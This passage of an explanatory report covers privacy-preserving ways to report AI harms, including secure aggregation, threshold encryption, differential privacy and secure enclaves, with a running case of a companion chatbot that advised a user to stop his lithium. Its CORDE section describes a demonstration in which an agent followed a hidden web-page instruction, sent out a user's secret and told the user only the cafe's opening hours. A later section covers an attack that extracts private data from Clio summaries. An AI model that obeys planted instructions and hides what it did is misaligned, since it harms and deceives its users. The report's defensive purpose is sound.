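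The reporter gives her name and phone number on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and can call her if something is unclear. When they have finished, they date-stamp the strip and return it to her as proof that she reported, and they keep no record of who she is. They remove or generalize details such as exact dates before adding the report to a public database.

She has good reason to want that proof, because the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days. The FAA also generally can't use the report against her. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

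A charity could do the same for Owen. It could phone him, look at the screenshots, ask Rhys for permission and send the developer a version without names. After answering the developer's questions, it would delete its notes on the brothers. A court could still order the charity to hand over its files, but they would no longer include those notes. The charity would need to tell callers about any legal duty to keep records or to report a danger to someone's life.

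The comparison has limits. Pilots are trained observers who can describe what the aircraft did, while Owen has seen eleven screens of a conversation between two other parties. NASA also can't tell a reporter what came of her report after returning her strip. Owen wants an answer, so the charity should give him a case number he can use to check for one.

### Proving who you are

Many reports need no proof of identity. A developer can test whether its model tells people to stop taking lithium without knowing who Owen is. Proof matters when a false report would hurt someone else, for example by getting a true statement suppressed or giving the sender access to a stranger's account.

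| Check | What it can prove | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing beyond the report | Lying is easy |
| Case number and PIN | The same person has come back | Nothing more | Anyone who finds both can pose as the reporter |
| Helpline's confirmation | A helpline has checked the claim | The reporter's identity, to the helpline | The recipient must trust the helpline |
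| Identity document | The reporter's legal name | Name, face, date of birth and document number | Copies can leak |
| Face scan | The reporter looks like the person in a picture | A face, which she can't replace | Software makes mistakes, and a deepfake may fool it |
| Anonymous credential | One fact that a trusted body has checked | Only that fact, to the recipient | Somebody must issue it, and the holder can lend it |

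Companies often ask for an identity document because it is familiar, but a breach can expose those documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that an attacker had broken into the systems of its customer support contractor. Discord estimated that the attacker may have seen photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The attacker also obtained some users' names, email addresses and messages to support staff, and tried to extort money from Discord.

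Such a leak would be worse at a harm-report desk, because each passport would be stored with a complaint about a fake nude or a psychiatric crisis. A company that must see a document should delete the copy as soon as someone has checked it and keep only a note of the result. It can also let the reporter cover the document number and anything else the company doesn't need.

The court's judgment is much better evidence for Colette than a passport, since it names the head teacher as the defendant and Colette as a witness. A passport would show that she has the name in the chatbot's answer, but not whether she stole the money. The developer may need to see identification only if it has reason to doubt that she is the Colette named in the judgment.

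Owen needs to show that Rhys agrees to the report. The app could display a one-time code in Rhys's account for him to give Owen. That would connect the report to the right account without anyone having to show a passport. This check isn't perfect, since Owen could get the code by borrowing his brother's phone.

A face scan makes most sense for Ingrid, whose complaint is about a fake picture of herself. But the company would have to compare the scan with the picture, and would then hold a scan of her real face as well as the fake. A helpline could instead look at the picture, speak to her on a video call, and confirm to the company that she is the person shown. She would then have to trust one organisation rather than everyone who receives her report.

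#### Anonymous credentials

With an ordinary confirmation, the helpline and the company could compare records and work out which client filed which report. An anonymous credential prevents this. The helpline can create one with a blind signature, signing a number without seeing it.

Suppose a helpline has confirmed that Owen is a close relative of someone the app harmed. The helpline publishes two numbers, 55 and 3, and keeps a third, 27, secret. The result of every calculation is the remainder after division by 55.

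1. Owen picks 9 as his credential number and 2 as a disguise. He multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 17, and sends 17 to the helpline.
2. The helpline raises 17 to its secret power, 27. The remainder is 8, which it sends back.
3. Owen divides 8 by 2 to remove the disguise. The result, 4, is the helpline's signature on 9.
4. Owen gives the company 9 and 4. The company raises 4 to the public power, 3, and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. The signature is valid.

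The helpline has seen only 17 and 8, and the company has seen only 9 and 4. With a different disguise, 17 could have come from another number, so comparing records wouldn't identify Owen. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the credential number before signing it. Without the hash, a cheat could choose a signature first and calculate a number to fit it.

The method hides Owen only among the helpline's other clients. If the helpline issued only one credential that month, the company could ask who received it. The signature also doesn't stop him from lending the credential to a friend, or from filing many reports with it unless the company rejects numbers it has already seen. The method doesn't help Colette, who has to give the developer her name before it can correct what the chatbot tells people about her.

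## Combining reports that stay private

Owen's report describes one conversation, and the app's maker could dismiss it as an oddity or blame it on Rhys's illness. If forty other families report the same behaviour, it becomes much harder to dismiss, and engineers can look for what the cases have in common. But a database of these reports would attract hackers, blackmailers and lawyers. Several methods let an organisation learn about the pattern without reading every report.

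### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues proposed "aggregated individual reporting" in 2025 and revised the proposal in June 2026. Under the proposal, people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when the combined result meets a condition. For the companion app, the condition might be a certain number of reports of advice to stop taking medicine per million conversations, and the action might be a return to an older model.

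Many complaint systems never combine the reports they receive. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. FairFare, by contrast, collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers and calculates averages. Drivers used the results to organise, and the figures influenced legislation.

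The choice of who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve:

| Who runs it | In Rhys's case | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company that trained the model | Check its own records and change the model | It can ignore or hide unwelcome results |
| A client of the developer | The companion app's maker | Change the app and press the developer for a fix | It can't change the model itself |
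| An outside body | A charity or regulator | Publicise the problem or take legal action | It sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

A client can be a good choice when its interests match those of the people affected. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that studied clinicians' feedback on an AI tool for writing medical notes. The hospital could warn its staff about common errors and report them to the company that made the tool. The maker of Rhys's app, by contrast, would be collecting evidence against its own product.

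An outside body has less reason to hide the results, but it can't force a company to act on them. The non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, especially to people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

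### What vaccine reports can reveal

The closest precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Food and Drug Administration. Patients, relatives and doctors can report any health problem that follows a vaccination. The agencies accept reports without judging whether the vaccine was the cause, and analysts look for problems that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine.

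According to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, the first reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after mRNA vaccination against COVID-19 came from Israel in April 2021. *Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination* states that by June, VAERS had 1,226 reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccination and the CDC had counted 296 million doses. That is about four reports per million doses. It isn't the rate at which the vaccines caused myocarditis, because some cases went unreported and some reported ones would have happened anyway.

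The average also didn't show who was most at risk. The CDC found that the risk was higher particularly among males aged 12 to 29. Its advisory committee concluded on June 23 that the benefits of vaccination still clearly outweighed the risk, and the CDC advised telling healthcare providers about the risk so that they could inform patients. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed sooner which group was affected if they had broken the VAERS reports down by demographic group from the start.

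An AI reporting system would need similar details to find a fault that affects only teenagers or Spanish speakers. But each extra detail makes a report easier to trace, as the cathedral organ did in Rhys's transcript.

AI developers have two advantages over VAERS. They usually know how many conversations their systems have had, so they can turn reports into rates, whereas VAERS doesn't record how many people received a vaccine. They can also test a suspected fault by giving the model the same input hundreds of times.

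### Two meanings of federated reporting

"Federated reporting" can mean that several organisations keep separate databases but describe incidents in a shared format, such as the one FLARE-AI uses. A regulator's software can then read a helpline's reports. This makes reports easier to combine but doesn't keep them private, because the regulator still receives them.

The term can also mean that the reports never leave the organisations that hold them. Suppose three helplines have taken calls about Rhys's app. They agree on a question, such as "How many callers this month said that the app advised someone to stop taking prescribed medicine?" Each helpline searches its own files and sends only its count. Nobody outside a helpline reads its files, and there is no central database for hackers to steal.

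The helplines must interpret the question the same way. If one counts advice to skip a single dose and another doesn't, the total means little. They may also count Owen twice if he called two of them, and they can't check for this without comparing callers.

Even a count can reveal private information. If a helpline serves one small town and reports a single case, people there may guess whose it is. Secure aggregation hides each helpline's count and reveals only the total across all of them.

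### Adding counts without revealing them

Suppose the three helplines, A, B and C, have 14, 9 and 23 reports. Each pair privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999. A and B choose 312, A and C choose 845, and B and C choose 127. One member of each pair adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. If the result is below 0 or above 999, the helpline adds or subtracts 1,000 to bring it back into range.

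| Helpline | Real count | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 + 312 + 845 = 1,171 | 171 |
| B | 9 | 9 − 312 + 127 = −176 | 824 |
| C | 23 | 23 − 845 − 127 = −949 | 51 |

The three numbers add up to 1,046. The regulator subtracts 1,000 and gets 46, the correct total. The random numbers cancel out because each was added once and subtracted once.

The regulator can't work out A's count from 171, since any count could produce that number with suitable random numbers. But B and C could expose A's count by telling the regulator the random numbers they share with A. With only two helplines, each could find the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

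The calculation also fails if C loses its connection before sending its number. A and B's numbers add up to 995, which still includes the random numbers they share with C. In practical systems, participants hold encrypted pieces of one another's random numbers, so the others can remove a missing participant's numbers.

The regulator also cannot see whether a helpline has made a mistake. If B enters 90 instead of 9, the total rises by 81 and nothing looks wrong. Some systems require a cryptographic proof that each count lies within a plausible range, but 90 might fall within that range.

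The developer can learn from a total of 46 that a problem exists, but not what the chatbot wrote or what led up to it. Someone has to read at least some of the reports to find that out.

### Opening reports when enough of them match

Threshold reporting keeps reports encrypted until enough people have reported the same thing. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system. Brave, a browser company, developed it with researchers from Imperial College London to collect data about how people use software, but it could also carry harm reports.

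STAR uses secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. With a threshold of three, the pieces are points on a curve. Suppose the key is 42 and the curve is

y = 42 + 17x + 5x²

where y is the remainder after division by 101. Three people's devices each send one point:

| Report | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 64 |
| Second | 2 | 96 |
| Third | 3 | 37 |

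For these values of x, anyone with all three points can recover the key by calculating 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37. The answer is −59, and adding 101 gives 42.

With only the first two points, the third y could be any number from 0 to 100, and each value would give a different key. If the third y were 38, for example, the key would be 43. Two reports therefore don't rule out any of the 101 possible keys. A real key has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

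#### How strangers' devices choose the same curve

The people reporting have never met, so their devices must derive the curve from the report itself. Suppose Owen chooses "companion app: advised stopping prescribed medicine" from a menu and adds a redacted excerpt.

1. His device disguises the menu choice and sends it to a "randomness server". The server scrambles it with a secret key and sends it back, and the device removes the disguise. The server doesn't learn what Owen chose, but anyone who makes the same choice gets the same result.
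2. The device splits the result into three parts. It uses one to make the encryption key, one to define the curve and one as a tag.
3. It encrypts the menu choice and the excerpt, picks a random point on the curve, and sends the encrypted report, the point and the tag to a separate "aggregation server".
4. The aggregation server groups reports that have the same tag. Once a group reaches the threshold, the server recovers the key and opens every report in it, including the excerpts.

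Without the randomness server, anyone could guess a menu choice and calculate its key. Menu choices are easy to guess, so Davidson and colleagues add a delay. Devices contact the randomness server in one period and send their reports in the next, after that server has replaced its secret key. By the time the aggregation server receives a report, it can no longer use the old key to test guesses. This protection depends on the two servers' operators not working together.

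The new key also produces new tags, so Owen's report wouldn't match an identical report from the next period. This matters little for browser statistics, which arrive in large numbers, but it could prevent reports of a rare harm from being matched. Longer periods would allow more matches but also give an attacker more time to guess.

The operator of the aggregation server can count the reports that share a tag even while unable to read them. An operator who also has the senders' internet addresses can tell that Owen and someone else have complained about the same thing. Davidson and colleagues suggest sending reports through a proxy that removes the addresses.

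Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. In their tests, the aggregation server processed a million reports in about 20 seconds.

### Callisto's matching system

Callisto, a US non-profit, uses secret sharing to match people who have been sexually assaulted by the same person. Many survivors don't want to be the only accuser. Rajan, Qin and colleagues explain how the matching works in *Callisto* (2018).

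A survivor records what happened and identifies the perpetrator by an email address, phone number or social media account. Her device scrambles this identifier with the help of a key server, much as in STAR. Callisto's threshold is two, so it uses a straight line instead of a curve. Each report contains one point on the line, and two points are enough to recover the key.

After a match, an outside lawyer assigned to each survivor opens her report, contacts her and explains her options. The survivors can then decide whether to meet or act together. Callisto's staff never have a key to the identifying details, so a court can't make them decrypt a report. Attorney-client privilege protects what a survivor tells the lawyer. A helpline collecting reports about chatbots could use the same arrangement.

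*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes Callisto's early use at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't, but the visitors may already have been more willing to report.

Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, who interviewed Callisto's chief executive, report that anyone with a US college email address has been able to use the system since October 2023. Callisto says that survivors in 49 states have opened accounts and that, in some cases, three or more have named the same person.

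One student decided to report her former partner only if he might have harmed other people. She entered his details and had a match within months. Her statement appears in a post that Callisto published when it was close to shutting down for lack of money. *A Terrible Human Problem* (Doleac, 2026) describes Callisto as still operating in October. A reporting system for AI would need steadier funding, because sealed reports are no use if the organisation closes before a match arrives.

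Matching reports is easier for Callisto than it would be for a chatbot helpline, because a phone number identifies one person and everyone can write it the same way. People describe a chatbot's behaviour in many ways.

### Adding noise to a published count

Secure aggregation and threshold reporting can both reveal exact totals. If a regulator publishes a count of 46 on Monday and 47 on Tuesday, someone who knows that Owen called in between may conclude that he made a report. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published count.

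A privacy parameter called epsilon, written ε, determines how much noise to add. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With a common type of noise, called Laplace noise, the chance that the published count is wrong by more than t is

P = e^(−εt)

If each person can file only one report and ε is 0.1, the published count has a 5% chance of being wrong by more than 30.

| Real count | Range that contains 95% of published counts | What a reader can conclude |
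|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 to 230 | Many people reported the problem |
| 2 | −28 to 32 | Perhaps nobody did |

The noise is the same for both counts because it is meant to hide one person, who can change either count by only 1. It is small compared with 200 but much larger than 2. Even if nobody had reported the problem, the published count would be at least 2 about 40% of the time. A real count of 200 would be published as less than 100 about once in 44,000 times.

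With ε at 0.1, Owen's report can make any published result at most 1.105 times as likely. If his neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that he had reported the app, the published count could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. With ε at 1, the published count would usually be off by less than 3, but the neighbour's estimate could rise to 73%.

Each new release weakens the protection. If the regulator publishes the same count every week for a year with new noise each time, readers can average out much of the noise. The values of ε add up to 5.2 over the year, and in the worst case the neighbour could become more than 99% sure. The regulator should therefore limit the total ε for the year and publish less often.

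If the regulator adds the noise itself, it still sees the exact total. Each helpline could instead add a little noise to its count before disguising it for secure aggregation, so that nobody would see the exact total.

### When a real harm stays below the threshold

Suppose the companion app persuades 1,000 people to stop taking their medicine and 2% of these cases lead to a report, or about 20 reports. If the threshold is 50, all of them stay sealed. If people decide independently whether to report, the chance of getting at least 50 reports is less than one in 100 million. STAR would reveal to the aggregation server that about 20 people had reported the same thing, but not what it was.

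At that reporting rate, the app would have to harm about 2,500 people before the developer could expect 50 reports. With a threshold of 10, the reports about the original 1,000 people would open more than 99% of the time. But a lower threshold hides each person among fewer others.

A reporting rate of 2% is low but plausible. *Frequency and Associations of Adverse Reactions of COVID-19 Vaccines* cites an estimate that as many as 98% of adverse drug reactions go unreported in systems that wait for people to come forward. By that estimate, one report could represent 50 cases. Reporting rates for AI harms may be quite different. For example, victims of image abuse surveyed by Umbach and colleagues reported it far more often.

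A small number of reports can justify action. In July 1999, the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed a bowel obstruction after receiving a new rotavirus vaccine, and recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Later studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants and confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market. The physician Jake Scott recounts this history in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. A threshold of 50 reports would have kept those 15 sealed, and noise with an ε of 0.1 could easily have hidden them.

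#### Unequal reporting

Some groups report much more often than others. Suppose the app harms 1,000 English speakers and 4,000 Spanish speakers. If 6% of the English speakers report it but only 0.5% of the Spanish speakers do, perhaps because the form is only in English, the developer can expect about 60 reports from English speakers and 20 from Spanish speakers. With a separate threshold of 50 reports for each language, the developer would probably learn only about the harm to English speakers, even though it affected fewer people.

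Dai and colleagues suggest making explicit assumptions about how much reporting rates can differ, or checking a sample of reports against other information. The developer could also look for the fault in a sample of Spanish conversations, but its staff would then read the chats of people who never complained.

Publicity and money can also change the number of reports. In October 2026, the US health department announced a plan to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Scott objects that payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. If a chatbot company started paying for harm reports, it would have trouble comparing the new counts with the old ones.

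#### One person posing as many

One person with 50 accounts could reach a threshold of 50 and make a harmless model look dangerous. Fake reports can also expose genuine ones. If the threshold is three, an attacker who correctly guesses Owen's menu choice can open Owen's report by submitting two fake ones with the same choice. The attacker could be the company that runs the aggregation server.

Davidson and colleagues don't try to prevent this, because they consider every threshold system vulnerable to it. STAR's delay helps a little, since the attacker must choose what to guess before seeing any reports from that period.

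Callisto derives the position of each point from the user's ID, so a second report from the same account about the same perpetrator produces the same point and can't match the first. Someone with two accounts could still match with themselves. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger found that assailants often enter their own social media accounts, and could learn this way whether anyone has reported them. Callisto's lawyers therefore check each report before they put survivors in touch.

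A harm-reporting system could require an anonymous credential from a helpline and allow one report per credential on each subject. The helpline would have to make sure that nobody received more than one credential. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a system, WhoToo, that keeps the identities of both accuser and accused confidential but can trace false accusations. Tracing would discourage false reports, but it could also deter honest people who fear that someone will wrongly call their report false.

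#### Reports that don't match exactly

STAR matches only identical values. "It told him to stop his lithium" and "The bot said to skip his tablets" would get different tags, even if they described the same fault. Menus solve this, but similar options can split related reports. If the 20 reports about the companion app were divided equally among four such options, each would have only five, and even a threshold of 10 would keep them all sealed.

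Broader options would group more reports together, but some reports in a group would describe unrelated faults. A menu also can't list a problem that nobody has thought of, and Dai and colleagues value individual reports partly because they reveal such problems. Adding an "other" option would not solve this with STAR, because every report filed under it would have the same tag. The group would soon reach the threshold, and the server would open all of those reports even though they had nothing else in common.

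A helpline worker could read each description and choose the option, if the reporter is willing to trust the helpline. Software on the reporter's device could do this more privately, but its mistakes would put some reports in the wrong group.

#### Harms that can't wait

Nobody should have to wait for two strangers to file matching reports before a developer learns that its chatbot has told someone to stop taking lithium. Colette's report might never find a match. Before sealing a report, the system should ask whether it involves death, serious injury, immediate danger or false claims about a named person. If it does and the reporter agrees, the system should send it straight to a human reviewer.

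The system in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* lets people choose how many matches must exist before anyone can read their reports. Rajan and colleagues rejected that option for Callisto because it seemed unreasonable to ask a distressed person to choose a number with no clear basis. The same concern applies to someone in Owen's position. The reporting system can instead set the threshold by type of harm and let him choose between sending the report now and waiting for others.

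### Whether AI developers use these methods

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public or non-proprietary system in mainstream use for aggregating individual reports about AI. In their speculative ChatGPT example, OpenAI would collect transcripts and return to an older model if many people reported the same dangerous behaviour. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update built up on social media, where likes and reposts showed how many people agreed. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by topic, but it analyses ordinary chats rather than complaints.

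Developers may still combine complaints without telling anyone, for example by counting thumbs-down ratings or sorting support emails by subject. But the company can read all of that material, so the people who complain get none of the protection that secure aggregation or a threshold would give them. For now, if Owen wants his report counted with others without giving the company a transcript, he can ask a helpline or regulator whether it keeps a tally of similar cases.

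## Examining reports inside a secure enclave

A count of complaints doesn't show engineers how the chatbot led up to its advice. Software in a secure enclave can read a whole conversation while the developer's staff receive only a result of a type agreed in advance. The result could be a redacted summary, a category such as "advised stopping prescribed medicine", or an update to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to recognise such advice.

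Suppose Rhys has recovered and is willing to let the model's developer learn from his seven weeks of conversation. He exports the transcript from the companion app and gives it to Owen to send, but he doesn't want an engineer to read what he wrote about his marriage.

### From transcript to result

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so someone who controls the server should see only scrambled data. Owen also needs to know which program is running inside. Remote attestation gives him a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program.

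1. The developer publishes the program's source code. Independent reviewers read it, build the program themselves and publish its fingerprint, a cryptographic hash of the program and its settings. Say the fingerprint begins 7f3a.
2. A server loads the program into an enclave, and the processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded. The program creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key for decrypting the data, which never leaves the enclave.
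3. Owen's phone sends the server a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number, the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The phone checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the fingerprints. If the statement has 91bc instead of 7f3a, the server is running a different program and the phone sends nothing.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the transcript with the public key and uploads it. The developer's other computers can store the file but can't read it.
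6. The program decrypts the transcript, and a language model inside the enclave reads it and fills in a form. Only the form leaves.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old statement from when the server ran the approved program. The signed statement must also include the public key. Otherwise the developer could forward a genuine statement with its own public key and read everything Owen sent.

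### What the result can give away

A 200-word summary could include Rhys's name, job and diagnosis, but a form limits how much can be disclosed. The form might offer 40 kinds of behaviour, 12 classes of medicine, five levels of severity, and a yes-or-no question about whether earlier messages contributed. That makes 4,800 possible results, so even a dishonest program that used the form as a secret code could reveal less information than a four-digit PIN contains.

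But an engineer would learn very little about the conversation from the form. A summary could describe how the chatbot kept returning to an old complaint about a doctor, treated each new event as proof of it, and then suggested skipping a dose. An engineer could build a test from that. But the model might leave in a private detail like the cathedral organ, so the program could send the summary to Owen's phone first and release it only after he and Rhys had approved it.

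A classifier update contains only numbers, but it can still reveal something about the conversation. If the program trained the classifier on Rhys's transcript alone, someone could compare the classifier before and after the update to see which phrases it had learned to react to. Training on many reports at once, with added noise, would limit this.

The enclave could also help verify that a transcript is genuine. Owen might have edited the transcript, and the program can't detect that from the text. If the app's maker signed every exported transcript, the program could check the signature and mark the form "genuine" without passing on Rhys's account name. The app's maker already has the original conversation, so the enclave would hide it only from the model's developer.

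Software in an enclave could confirm that Ingrid's picture shows a nude adult before StopNCII accepted its hash, so no moderator would have to look at the picture. The same check would reject the head teacher's newspaper photograph, but it wouldn't catch a real nude altered to match another picture's hash. Ingrid would also have to upload the picture itself instead of just its hash.

### Why someone has to read the code

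Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that emailed Rhys's transcript to the developer's entire staff would also have a fingerprint, and the processor would sign a statement about it in the same way. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that putting software in a protected environment doesn't restrict what the software sends over the network or writes to disk. They assume that users will review the code themselves or rely on an auditor they trust.

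Owen can't review the code, so a helpline or regulator would have to hire reviewers who can. They need the full source code and a way to build it that always produces the same fingerprint. Otherwise, they can't know that the code they read is the code on the server. They also need to see the language model, the instructions it receives and the rules about what may leave the enclave.

Each update requires a new review, because any change to the program changes its fingerprint. If the developer releases a version every week and a review takes a month, Owen's phone must either reject the current version or accept it unreviewed. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk about OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties.

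A transparency log helps with part of this. It is a public record of every approved version, designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If phones accept only versions in the log, a developer who gives Owen a special version that leaks his data will leave evidence that others can find.

### Google's private counts

Google already runs a system that combines enclaves, a language model and differential privacy. It analyses transcripts from Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that Google wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, business meetings or something else, without its staff reading the transcripts.

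Only people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part. Their phones encrypt some of the transcripts and attach an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. A key server, itself inside an enclave, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), one advantage is that each phone has to check only the key server, which then checks the other programs, so the analysis can begin long after the upload.

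Inside the enclave, Google's small Gemma 3 model assigns each transcript to a topic. Another program counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the totals and releases them. In an example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for "alien encounter" because that topic is too rare.

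Google publishes the code, so outsiders can build it and compare the result with the public log. Google can also change the question it asks the model without weakening the guarantee, because the noise hides each person's answer whatever the question is. Lagzdin and Ramage's example, "is the user frustrated?", is close to a question about harm.

Owen's report would need tighter control over the question, because the form covers a single conversation and its answers aren't combined with those from other users. A developer that could change the question freely could ask for identifying details, such as whether the user tunes organs.

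The length of Rhys's transcript would be a bigger problem for Google's system than the number of inputs. According to Tandon, the system processes batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs, using ordinary processors and a model with 4 billion parameters. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still difficult to run this way. If Rhys's conversation has 4,000 messages averaging 50 words, its 200,000 words are about twice what the small Gemma model can process at once. Splitting the conversation could hide the gradual build-up that Owen wants someone to notice.

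Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge several gaps. Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads by the deadline it sets. The enclave also doesn't hide the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or the pattern of its memory use, all of which can reveal something about the data. An unusually long upload alone might single out Rhys.

Google's descriptions of the privacy guarantee also differ. Lagzdin and Ramage say that it applies to each user, while Cheu and colleagues apply it to each upload. The two are equivalent if everyone uploads once, but someone who uploads seven transcripts gets weaker protection unless Google schedules or groups them carefully.

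### A private investigation of one incident

Google's system can't investigate individual complaints. CORDE, a prototype that Shiina and colleagues built at the Japanese company Acompany, comes closer. It runs an AI agent inside an enclave. Before it sends out any information about the user, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

In their demonstration, which used invented data, a user told the agent a secret and asked it not to share it. Later the user asked for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning this. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours.

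The user found the leak in the log and complained to the provider, sending only a summary of the incident. A second AI agent then examined the saved conversation inside the enclave. It identified the malicious instruction as the cause and wrote a report that left out the secret. The system logged this report before the provider received it, so the user could check what it contained.

This is almost exactly what Owen wants, but one successful demonstration doesn't show how often such an investigator would find the right cause. Shiina and colleagues measured speed instead, and found that logging increased the time per task by 0.44% on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in which agents make many calls to outside services.

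A dishonest provider could keep two logs and show users the harmless one. Both could pass attestation, since both would run the approved program. CORDE therefore gives each log its own cryptographic key, and the user's device checks that it is reading the log the AI agent writes to. The provider could still hide information in a coded entry. Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the entry would stay in the log and someone could examine it later.

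Rhys would have benefited only if the companion app had run on a system like this from his first message. His conversation was never private from the app's maker, and an enclave can't make it private afterwards.

### Private AI at Apple, WhatsApp and OpenAI

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and WhatsApp's Private Processing can summarise a user's messages. Both use protected servers that are meant to prevent the company from seeing the content. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such systems offer real privacy benefits but weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust, among others, the hardware's manufacturer and the systems that monitor for abuse.

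Apple and WhatsApp return the result to the person who asked for it, and their engineers don't receive a diagnosis when an answer is harmful. These systems show that a company can run language models on private data for a great many people. They also make harm reports more important, because the company can't look up the conversation.

OpenAI is testing a similar system for businesses. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began a small pilot on November 25 in which prompts and answers stay encrypted while enclaves process them. OpenAI hasn't set a date for general release.

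A related system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across a customer's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to share more. The announcement describes encryption and automated review but doesn't mention enclaves. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

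Such a system could still cover Rhys's app, because the app's maker is a business customer of a developer. But the alerts are about dangerous users, such as someone planning a cyberattack, and Rhys was harmed. If an alert did concern him, the app's maker would receive the full version and might prefer not to pursue it.

### Clio's summaries

Anthropic's Clio finds patterns in conversations with its Claude models without using enclaves. *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 paper about attacking Clio, describes how it works. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, with 1 for summaries that contain names or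 other direct identifiers.

Clio works on conversations that Anthropic already holds, so users depend on the company's rules about which employees may open them. Outsiders can't check those rules the way they can check Google's code. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone. Anthropic's own privacy tests suggested that such problems were unlikely.

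*CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges that confidence by describing how to extract private information from Clio's summaries. The minimum group size is a weak point. An attacker who knew something about Rhys's conversation could write 49 similar ones, and Rhys's could then be the only conversation in a group of 50 that the attacker didn't write.

Differential privacy offers a firmer limit. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a Google method that adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it picks keywords for each group. A language model then turns the keywords into a summary. Rare problems tend to disappear from the results, as they do with any noisy count.

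Only the prototype by Shiina and colleagues has dealt with an individual complaint:

| System | What the software reads | What leaves, and who receives it | Uses enclaves | Handles harm reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Recorder analysis | Transcripts from people who opted in | Noisy topic counts, to Google | Yes | No |
| Apple and WhatsApp | Users' requests and messages | An answer, to the user | Yes | No |
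| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Business customers' prompts and answers | Alert type and severity, to OpenAI; the full alert, to the customer | Not mentioned | No, it looks for misuse |
| Clio | Conversations with Claude | Summaries of groups, to Anthropic | No | No |
| CORDE | One user's saved conversation | An investigator's report, to the provider; a copy, to the user | Yes | In one demonstration |

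### Attacks on the hardware

All the enclave systems depend on attackers being unable to extract the processor's secrets. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard to intercept the data passing through.

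Battering RAM and WireTap work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and therefore on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes, but that the attacker must also have taken control of the server's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

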